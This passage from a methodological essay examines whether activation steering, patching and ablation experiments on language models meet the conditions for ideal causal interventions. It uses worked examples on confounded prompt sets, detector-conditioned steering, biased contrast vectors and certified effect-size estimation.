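Because a prompt and an edit together determine the network's output, a single run contains no correlations, and I4 has no meaning for it. Correlations exist only across many runs, so the condition presupposes a distribution of prompts and a rule that assigns edits to them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* asks researchers to state both. It defines a score as an average over a distribution of inputs, D, and a distribution of interventions, Π, and draws from each separately:

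(prompt, intervention) ~ D × Π

Under this rule, the prompt gives no information about the edit. I4 requires slightly less, since it covers only the properties of a prompt that affect Y.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80 per cent of 50 formal prompts and 40 per cent of 50 informal ones. A researcher applies an edit to 40 of the formal prompts and 10 of the informal ones, and the edit has no effect.

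| | Formal prompts | Informal prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 32 of 40 succeed | 4 of 10 succeed | 72% |
| Not edited | 8 of 10 succeed | 16 of 40 succeed | 48% |

If the researcher runs all 100 prompts both with and without the edit, the model succeeds on 60 in each condition. The edit seems to raise success by 24 points when the researcher runs each prompt only one way, because formal prompts had an 80 per cent chance of receiving the edit and informal ones only 20 per cent, and formality affects success without going through X.

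Comparing formal prompts only with formal ones, and informal only with informal, would also give the right answer, but only because the researcher thought to record formality. Running each prompt twice, once with the edit and once without, controls for every property of the prompt, including those nobody has noticed.

Randomly choosing which 50 prompts to edit removes the bias on average but leaves chance differences. The edited half may contain more of the 60 prompts on which the model succeeds. In this example, the resulting gap in success rate between the halves has a standard deviation of about 10 points, which would fall to about 1 point with 10,000 prompts. Paired runs make this gap exactly zero with any number of prompts, provided the model's answers involve no random sampling.

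Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider it largely impossible to verify what a model would have done on the same prompt under an intervention nobody carried out. But researchers can usually make an activation edit and rerun the model on that prompt. The rerun shows what the edit does there, though not whether it changed the concept they had in mind.

### Edits that depend on the prompt

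Conditional steering assigns edits in a way that violates I4. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST for models that otherwise refuse every request when steered towards refusal. CAST uses one vector to represent a condition, such as a harmful request, and another to produce the behaviour. According to *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), it steers only if the cosine similarity between the current activation and the condition vector exceeds a threshold. CAST checks this once, while the model reads the prompt, and can then apply the behaviour vector to every word the model writes. One of the related methods in *GAPS* (2026) scales the steering strength by a trained probe's output.

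Such a detector is a poor way to assign edits in an experiment, though it may be useful in a product. If it fires on harmful requests, many of which the model already refuses, the model will probably refuse more of the steered requests than the unsteered ones even if the behaviour vector does nothing. Scaling the steering strength by a probe's output creates a graded version of the same problem.

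Running the selected prompts with and without steering removes this bias, but the result covers only prompts on which the detector fires. The effect may differ on other prompts. To find out, the researcher has to switch the detector off and steer those too.

The same problem arises without a detector when the edited model is run on one set of prompts and the unedited model on another. The sets can also come to differ after the runs, if some runs are discarded. Suppose that the edit in the 100-prompt example makes the output unreadable on a typical 30 of the informal prompts, and the researcher discards those runs. The edited model then succeeds on 48 of the remaining 70 prompts, or 69 per cent, while the unedited model succeeds on 60 per cent of all 100. Discarding the unedited runs on the same 30 prompts makes the two rates equal again.

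Researchers also choose edits as they go, often returning to those that have already had an effect. Suppose ablating one head causes failure in 50 per cent of trials and ablating another causes it in 10 per cent, an equally weighted average of 30 per cent. A researcher who tests the first head in 80 per cent of trials will observe failure in 42 per cent of all trials. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* corrects for this by weighting each trial by the intended probability of choosing its edit divided by the actual probability. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the first head and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the second, which restore the average to 30 per cent.

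The intended probabilities are part of the claim. One test compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version of it. When each retained unit in the simplified version had a 10 per cent chance of taking its value from another image, the two networks agreed 99.0 per cent of the time. With a 50 per cent chance, agreement fell to 68.9 per cent.

### Contrast prompts that differ in more than the concept

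A confounder can also enter when the researcher builds a steering vector by subtracting average activations. Suppose that the concept adds a vector c to the activation and formality adds a vector f. If 90 per cent of the prompts with the concept are formal, but only 20 per cent of the prompts without it are, the subtraction gives

c + (0.9 − 0.2)f = c + 0.7f

Adding this vector adds formality to the activation along with the concept. This violates I3, not I4, because the edit itself changes formality, which is another cause of Y. Running every prompt with and without the edit doesn't help, since every edited run receives the extra formality. The researcher needs contrast prompts with the same share of formal prompts in both sets.

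One way to keep a steering vector independent of confounders is to derive it from pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) does this with 100 subjects per concept, in pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) warns that if most of the old people in the examples are men, a vector for age will also change gender in the generated images.

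Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much a planted confounder harms steering. They built vectors for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, first with a natural mix of topics and then with about 90 per cent of the examples from one group of topics. With the skewed examples, the cosine between the vector and the topic direction was 0.849, so the component perpendicular to the topic had at most 53 per cent of the vector's length. The steering score, which combines the concept's presence with fluency and instruction following on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction raised it to 0.583, but that required topic labels.

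Xenos and colleagues' own remedy requires labels only for the concepts. It finds directions along which activations for the target concept are more spread out than those for the other concepts, measured from a common centre, and keeps only the part of the vector that lies along them. With the skewed examples, the resulting vector scored 0.543 and had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction. The method relies on the confounder also varying among the other concepts' examples. If an irrelevant feature varied only among the target's examples, the method would tend to keep that variation. More generally, according to Joshi and colleagues, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes cannot recover either one separately.

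### Unreliable vectors from balanced data

Steering vectors can be unreliable even when researchers have balanced the obvious confounders. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used 40 datasets of questions with two answers. They randomised whether A or B marked the answer that showed the target behaviour, and did the same for "Yes" and "No" where those were the answers. They measured how much each unit of steering strength changed the gap between the two answers' logits.

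In several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. The effect also depended on whether the desired answer was A or B, or "Yes" or "No", even though the training data were balanced. Tan and colleagues suspect that the vectors encode spurious features of the prompts. In the formula above, however, balancing removes the confounder from the vector completely. Alternatively, later layers may respond differently to the same vector depending on the format of the question. In that case, the effect itself varies between prompts, and the intervention violates none of Woodward's conditions.

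Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, and none clearly outperformed the others, but the vectors often pointed in different directions and had the opposite of the intended effect on many individual prompts. In a related master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) explains that a single direction is often a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. The results therefore don't establish that each vector picked up something from its type of prompt.

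Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual prompt pairs pointed the same way. Checking for this agreement is useful, but it cannot rule out a confounder. For example, if every prompt with the concept is also longer than its partner, the extra length may make the differences agree more.

### When a detector hides a confounded vector

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a case with both faults. They asked a small Llama model whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered "entailment", so it missed all 4,957 contradictions in one test set. They built a steering vector from the difference between the model's average activations on questions it got right and those it got wrong. Because the model got every entailment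 right and every contradiction wrong, the vector almost certainly encoded the difference between the two labels.

Yuan and Vlachos's steering vector made the model answer "contradiction" more often, even when that answer was wrong. When they applied it only to the kinds of question whose answer was "contradiction", accuracy rose to 100 per cent with no side effects, which made it seem that steering had repaired the model's reasoning. When they applied it to 500 questions whose answer was "entailment", accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, with 298 false contradictions.

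The rule for applying the vector turned steering on exactly when "contradiction" was correct, so the rule itself supplied the answer. If Y is whether the model answers correctly, the rule violates I4 because it depends on the true label, which also affects Y. Adding a constant to the labels' logits under the same rule also gave 100 per cent accuracy. Steering recovered all of the contradictions when applied only at the final label, but none when applied only while the model wrote out its reasoning.

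Yuan and Vlachos recommend reporting results with and without such a rule, and comparing steering with a direct change to the logits. They write that no steering strength restores the contradictions without destroying the entailments, but this conflicts with their table for steering without the rule, which lists 100 per cent accuracy on the original benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1. The collapse in accuracy may therefore be specific to the higher strength they selected, 1.5.

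### Source prompts that match the base prompt

Patching can violate I4 through the choice of source prompt. Researchers usually pick a source that resembles the base prompt, so the value they insert is correlated with the base prompt's other properties. Suppose Y = X + Z, where Z is 10 on long prompts and 4 on short ones, and X also tends to be higher on long prompts. If the researcher matches source and base prompts by length, the inserted values of X will tend to be higher when Z is higher.

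| Base prompt | X before | X after | Y before | Y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 5 | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Short | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

Within each pair, X and Y both rise by 1, which gives the correct effect of X on Y. But between the two patched runs, X rises from 2 to 6 and Y rises from 6 to 16, so the apparent effect is 2.5 per unit because it includes the effect of length.

Choosing sources at random fixes this. If each base prompt is equally likely to receive 2 or 6, Y averages 9 when X is 2 and 13 when X is 6, which gives the correct effect of 1 per unit. But the choice of source has to be independent of the base prompt. Resampling only from prompts with a different answer, as in the experiment on athletes and sports, makes the inserted value depend on the base prompt's answer.

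When X is only one of the features in the patched activation, random sources usually change more of the other features than matched sources do, which violates I3. The researcher can avoid both problems by using matched sources and reporting the change within each pair. Random sources are better for studying how Y varies with X across prompts, provided that the edit changes X alone.

### Advice on choosing prompt pairs

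*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends replacing key words with similar ones of the same token length, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The resulting prompts could equally have been drawn from the original set, so the patched values are ones the network naturally produces.

Zhang and Nanda also advise trying changes to different words in the prompt, because the choice affects which components an experiment finds. In the indirect object identification task, when they changed the second mention of the repeated name, patching single heads found at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names at the start of the prompt instead, almost every technique they tried found all three.

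Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that patching finds components that handle the difference between two prompts and misses those that handle what the prompts share. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" reveals where the model processes the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version of the same prompt reveals where the model stores the language. They suggest using prompts with small differences to explore a network. To confirm a proposed circuit, they suggest a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit supposedly depends on. The results still apply only to the kinds of prompt tested.

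Later work has made this advice more specific. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses one set of pairs that swaps the answer's letter and another that swaps its content. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) changes the facts or rules in a problem but keeps its format and length fixed. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark that assigns each input a fixed partner, so everyone who uses it tests the same pairs.

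Zhang and Nanda also recommend scoring a patch by the gap between the logits of the two prompts' answers. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) replaces this score in a task where the model names the larger of two numbers. If the source prompt contains 80 and 50 and the base prompt contains 20 and 50, a patch that merely copied the number 80 would raise the logit for 80 and seem to succeed. The paper therefore compares the logits for 20 and 50. The patch made the model name the smaller number in the base prompt, which would be 20 in this example, so it had carried over the position of the larger number, not the number itself.

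Software can catch some badly made pairs. *CircuitKIT* (2026) provides checks for differences in length, inconsistent labels and unintended shifts in meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends controls such as patching unrelated activations and repeating the experiment on new families of prompts.

*Compared to What?* (2026) supplies a control for changes to the prompt itself. It compares each change with a paraphrase that alters about as many tokens, to show how much a rewording of that size would change the output. In one medical description, changing the patient's gender altered one token out of 58, and so did the paraphrase. A rewrite in more colourful language changed 222 tokens, but the closest paraphrase found in 50 attempts changed only 142, so the control is weakest for the largest changes.

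### Randomised trials and instrumental variables

Resample ablation with a randomly drawn source prompt resembles a randomised trial, because the draw does not depend on the base prompt. Unlike a clinical researcher, someone studying a network on a fixed set of prompts can usually run each prompt both with and without the edit, so they need random sources only for comparisons across prompts.

Economists often cannot randomise, so they look for an instrumental variable. Reiss (2005) argues in *Causal Instrumental Variables and Interventions* that a good instrument must cause X, affect Y only through X, and share no causes with Y except those that act through the instrument and X. These requirements resemble I1, I3 and the encyclopedia's M3. Reiss includes no counterpart to I2, which he considers too strict for practical tests. Even a clinical trial violates I2 if some patients don't take their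 assigned treatment.

His example is Joshua Angrist's study of how military service affected men's later earnings. The United States drafted men partly by a lottery of birth dates, which raised the chance of being drafted by only 10 to 15 per cent. Men also served for other reasons, so the lottery did not cut service off from its other causes, but it was independent of family background and ability. In such a study, the effect of X is

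(difference in average Y) / (difference in average X)

If an unlucky number raised the chance of serving by 12 percentage points and lowered average earnings by $120, service would cost the men who served because of their number an average of $120/0.12 = $1,000. This assumes that an unlucky number led nobody to avoid serving.

Researchers could test conditional steering in the same way on a live service by tossing a coin for each conversation to decide whether to enable the detector. Suppose the detector would fire in 30 per cent of conversations, and the model succeeds in 66 per cent of conversations with it enabled and 60 per cent of those without. Because the coin is independent of the conversation, the 6-point difference is an unbiased estimate of the effect of enabling the detector. If enabling it matters only when it fires, steering raises success by 6/0.3 = 20 points in the conversations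 that trigger it. With stored prompts, researchers could measure this directly by running each prompt that triggers the detector both with and without steering. Researchers need the coin in a live experiment because a user who has reacted to one reply cannot react afresh to another.

As in the placebo example, randomisation does not ensure that an intervention affects Y only through X. If men with unlucky numbers stayed at university to avoid the draft, the lottery would also have affected their earnings through education.

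## Whether an edit must be ideal to support a causal claim

Economists use the draft lottery as evidence of what military service did to earnings, although it was not an ideal intervention on service. Researchers who edit networks are often in a similar position, since many of their edits fail at least one of Woodward's conditions when X is a concept. A sceptic could argue that such edits show nothing about what concepts cause:

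1. A concept causes an output only if some ideal intervention on the concept would change the output.
2. The edits that researchers use are not ideal interventions on concepts.
3. So experiments with these edits do not show that concepts cause outputs.

The first premise is part of Woodward's definition. The second is true of many published edits but not of every edit, because subtracting a·u in the two-feature example was an ideal intervention on a.

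Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The definition concerns what *would* happen under an ideal intervention, not how anyone finds out. The sceptic also needs the false premise that only an ideal intervention can show what one would do. Nobody has moved the moon, but physicists know that moving it would change the tides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a well-supported theory can sometimes predict the result of a physically impossible intervention.

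### Learning from an imperfect edit

An imperfect edit can support a causal claim if its result must be close to that of an ideal edit. Suppose an edit lowers a logit by 3, and other evidence limits its side effects on the logit to 0.5 in either direction. If the effects are additive, the change in the concept lowered the logit by between 2.5 and 3.5, so the concept is a cause. If the side effects could be as large as 4, the same result doesn't show whether the change in the concept raised or lowered the logit.

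The sceptic can accept this arithmetic and ask where the limit comes from. Comparisons with random vectors don't provide a limit, and comparisons with vectors for other concepts reveal only the side effects that many steering vectors share.

Side effects can also be larger than the effect under study. In the two-feature example with Y = a + 2b, the edit removed the part of h along a's reading direction. The resulting change in a lowered Y by 1, but the side effect on b raised Y by 1.2, so Y rose by 0.2 overall.

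### Measuring and undoing side effects

The side effects of an edit are unusually easy to study in a neural network. Geiger and colleagues remark that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) similarly describes networks as complete causal graphs. A researcher with a network's code can record every activation before and after an edit and overwrite any of them, whereas a doctor who gives a patient a drug cannot record all its other effects on the body, let alone reverse them.

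In the example, the faulty edit left h at (0.96, 1.28), with b at 1.6 instead of 1. A researcher who measures b can restore it to 1 by subtracting 0.6·v, which is (0.36, 0.48), from h. The result is (0.6, 0.8), the same as the ideal edit gives.

But this works only if the researcher has thought of b. The code specifies neurons, heads and layers, and a complete record of their activations doesn't list the concepts they represent. The RAVEL benchmark, for instance, can detect side effects only on the attributes it tests. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* likewise notes that working through a network's operations one by one doesn't answer the questions people care about, such as whether it treats all groups fairly.

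Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, complains that Woodward's book says little about what variables are. To choose them, he suggests dividing a system into well-defined parts and using variables to describe the state of each part at a particular time. This suits a neural network, which divides into neurons and layers. For a system without obvious parts, such as water flowing down rapids, Hall accepts that no set of variables will stand out as the right one.

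Michael Strevens, who also reviewed the book, objected that Woodward defines causes only relative to a set of variables. Woodward replied that X is a cause without qualification if it is correctly represented as one relative to at least one set. This reply makes Hall's question more pressing, because a new choice of variables can seem to turn a feature into a cause, as happened when c replaced b in the two-feature example.

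In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If they are right, there may be no complete list of concepts to check an edit against. A researcher can still show that an edit left every concept on a stated list unchanged. This supports a narrower causal claim, which others can test by adding concepts to the list.

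### The charge of circularity

I3 requires every route from the edit to the output to pass through X. To check this, a researcher seems to need to know all the other routes through the network, but finding such routes is often the purpose of the experiment.

Woodward's defence is that the experimenter need not already know whether X affects Y, so the argument does not assume its answer. But the experimenter still needs to know about other routes from the intervention to Y. If that knowledge comes from earlier experiments, those experiments also had to satisfy I3, so the same problem arises for them.

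Hall suggests a way to stop this regress, building on a proposal by the philosopher Tim Maudlin. We imagine changing one local part of the world's complete physical state at one time, then work out what follows under the fundamental laws. An equation linking two variables is correct if it matches the results of such changes. This test can be stated without the concept of cause. Researchers can only imagine running it on an economy, but they can carry it out on a network, because the activations are the state and the code takes the place of the laws. The regress therefore ends for neurons, heads and layers.

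For concepts, researchers can combine several imperfect edits. Return to the case where Y = a + 2b, and suppose the researcher knows only that Y is some weighted sum pa + qb. Removing the part of h along u changes a by −1.6, b by 0 and Y by −1.6. Removing the part along the reading direction changes a by −1, b by 0.6 and Y by 0.2. So:

- −1.6p = −1.6
- −p + 0.6q = 0.2

The solution is p = 1 and q = 2, which is correct. Neither edit was an ideal intervention on a, and the researcher didn't need to know beforehand whether b affected the output. The solution also predicts that subtracting a·u will lower Y by 1. If the edits had changed an unlisted feature that affects Y, or if the effects were not additive, this prediction would probably fail.

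A researcher can even detect a route without knowing what lies along it. In one of Hall's examples, a neuron C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. C also suppresses a neuron B, which would otherwise fire and make E fire. A model containing only the chain from C to D to E predicts that E won't fire if C doesn't. But E still fires, because B takes over, much as backup heads do in GPT-2.

Someone who did not know about B could discover the gap by controlling C and D separately. When D is held silent, switching C off makes E fire, so C must affect E by a route that does not pass through D. The correct equation for these three neurons is E = 1 − C + CD, where 1 means firing and 0 means silent.

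The equivalent test of I3 is to apply the edit while holding X at its unedited value. If the output still changes, the edit affects it by a route that bypasses X. A researcher can hold X fixed exactly in code when X is an attention head's whole output. If X is a concept, holding it fixed requires a way to change that concept without disturbing anything else, and a researcher who had one could have used it to make the original edit.

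### Editing only to control behaviour

Someone who wants a model to stop insulting users needs an edit that works and may not care whether it is surgical. If adding a vector reduces insults on the same prompts, adding the vector causes the reduction, whatever the vector represents.

*the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* describes a related disagreement among researchers. Neel Nanda prefers to judge progress by results on real models, even when researchers only partly understand them. Leo Gao defends the more ambitious goal of finding circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he expects deeper understanding to carry over better when models change.

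Joshi and colleagues object to a purely practical standard, arguing that passing a test justifies confidence in other settings only if the test rules out internal mechanisms that would pass it but fail in use. They cite edits to a model's stored facts that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of text. A pill that works only through patients' expectations may likewise stop working once they learn what is in it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that steering may suppress the symptoms of a problem without changing the computation behind it.

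These are good reasons to test an edit widely, but they don't show that it must be surgical. A surgical edit can also fail on new prompts if later layers use the concept differently there. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive robustness testing partly addresses the problem. The practical standard is therefore reasonable when developers can test an edit under the conditions where people will use it. It is much weaker for rare or dangerous situations that tests can't reproduce, since confidence then depends on knowing why the edit works.

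Side effects matter both for controlling a model and for testing a causal claim, but not always the same ones. Suppose a vector reduces insults partly by making the model more formal. A developer may not mind, but the change in formality confounds the result for a researcher studying hostility. If the vector also makes the model worse at arithmetic, that is a problem for the developer but may not affect the researcher's claim about insults.

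### Surgical edits and stable relationships

Mechanistic Validity, a framework for judging claims about circuits, sorts existing ways of measuring networks by which part of a claim they support. Its guide to Woodward ranks mean ablation above zero ablation because an average is supposedly a more natural value than zero. It prefers resampling to both because resampling tests many natural values instead of one, and it recommends graded noise for a similar reason.

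The guide defines a cause as a variable whose relationship to the effect is invariant, meaning that it holds over a range of interventions. It separately requires interventions to be surgical, which is a condition on the manipulation rather than on the relationship it reveals. In Woodward's theory, X is a cause of Y if even one ideal intervention on X changes Y. Invariance matters for explanation. Hall reports that Woodward thinks a relationship explains nothing unless it holds under at least some changes in its own variables, and explains more if it also holds under changes in background conditions.

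The guide conflates the two requirements when it treats an uneven response to noise as a sign that the relationship is "fragile or confounded". The |X − 5| example showed that a surgical intervention can reveal an uneven relationship.

A confounded edit can also produce a smooth response. Suppose that Y = b in the two-feature example, so a has no effect on the output. Removing a quarter, half and then all of the activation's part along the reading direction of a raises Y from 1 to 1.15, 1.3 and 1.6. Y rises linearly with the amount removed, but the whole effect comes from b.

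The guide also measures how much a component's rank varies between zero, mean, resample and noise ablation, and treats high variation as a failure of invariance. Hall's discussion of defaults suggests another explanation for the variation. When we ask what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown a rock at a window, we imagine her standing idle rather than throwing the rock slightly differently, because idleness is her default state. A sparse autoencoder feature has a natural default of zero, since it is inactive on most inputs, but an attention head has no obvious default because it normally writes some vector on every prompt. Each type of ablation relies on a different assumption about what the head would otherwise have done, so the head's rank can vary even if every edit is surgical.

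Other parts of the Mechanistic Validity framework handle these issues better. *Design Principles* recommends reporting disagreement between methods as a finding. This may mean that one method is faulty, that the methods detect different real properties, or that the claim is too vague. *The Neuroscience Lens* lists specificity and control of confounds separately from consistency. Applying these criteria, *Case Study* rates the evidence for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small as "causally suggestive". It finds the evidence strongest on necessity and sufficiency, and weakest on specificity and confounds.

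### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state three things:

- the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer their question
- the intervention class, which is the set of manipulations the claim covers
- the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart

They illustrate the last with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them leaves both hypotheses about which one is magnetised in the same equivalence class, and only testing with a magnet distinguishes between the hypotheses.

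They also sort claims by Pearl's three levels of causal question, and apply these to a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Level | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | Refusal is readable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does setting the activations change how often the model refuses? | Editing here changes refusal in the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the edit will work against new attacks |
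| Counterfactual | Which change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt? | This change would have caused refusal on that run | The same change will work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence given for them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This count depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as suggesting a counterfactual claim, although many researchers may mean something weaker. Joshi and colleagues therefore call the gaps potential, and attribute them to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

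On their account, successful steering shows that a vector can be used to change the model's behaviour. To show that the model itself uses the vector as a variable for a concept, they want evidence that the effect transfers to other kinds of text, that it is specific, and that the edit combines predictably with other edits. Specificity bears on I3, while transfer concerns invariance. Millière and Buckner add a requirement from philosophical theories of representation. An activation pattern must carry information about a feature and affect behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the model must also be able to *mis*represent the feature.

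### Certifying the size of an effect

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* addresses a statistical problem that remains after a researcher has stated which prompts and interventions a claim covers. Each run gets a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher wants to know the average over all such runs. For a number of runs fixed in advance, a standard formula gives the number needed:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

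where ε is the margin of error and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. A margin of 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes 738 runs. The guarantee does not hold if the researcher keeps checking the average and stops when it looks good.

The paper therefore uses confidence sequences, ranges that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. The simplest version gives the check after run n an error allowance of 6δ/(π²n²). These allowances total at most δ, even if the checks continue forever. A second version narrows the range faster when scores vary little. In the paper's experiments, it typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs.

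The paper applies this to circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The score is the share of the correct name's lead that returns when the researcher restores a circuit's activations in a corrupted run:

(patched lead − corrupted lead) / (normal lead − corrupted lead).

Restoring a 13-head circuit recovered 97.2 per cent on average. The faster method certified an average above 95 per cent after 357 runs, while the simpler one could not within 2,000 runs. Restoring just the three name movers recovered 96.4 per cent. A high certified score therefore doesn't show that a circuit includes every component that normally contributes to the answer.

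The paper's limits on its scores can also hide problems. It counts any recovery above 100 per cent as 100 and any below zero as zero, so an edit that overshoots, as learned subspace patches often do, can get the same score as one that restores the normal lead exactly. A researcher could detect the excess by comparing the edit with a patch of the whole activation, but only by using the unclipped scores.

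The choice of score can also matter. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, three scores for comparing a network with its simplified version gave similar results when the interventions were mild. But when each retained unit had a 50 per cent chance of taking its value from another image, the estimated match was 67.4 per cent if the score counted matching answers and 57.8 per cent if it compared the probabilities the two networks gave to each answer. The paper recommends reporting results at several intervention strengths, and correcting for multiple comparisons when a researcher scans many components and reports the best.

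*Certified Interventional Fidelity* states that it solves the problem of estimation, not of identification. More runs give a more precise estimate of what an edit does, but they don't show whether the edit changed the right variable. Repeating the faulty edit in the two-feature example would only narrow the range of uncertainty around the wrong answer, a rise of 0.2.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a check that could expose such an error. Researchers would derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it blind on models they had not used to develop the idea. They would then intervene with controls and report effect sizes and possible confounds. If a model's output were still a + 2b but the two features' directions were perpendicular, the same edit would leave b unchanged and lower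 Y. Someone who believed that removing a raises Y would therefore predict the wrong result for that model.
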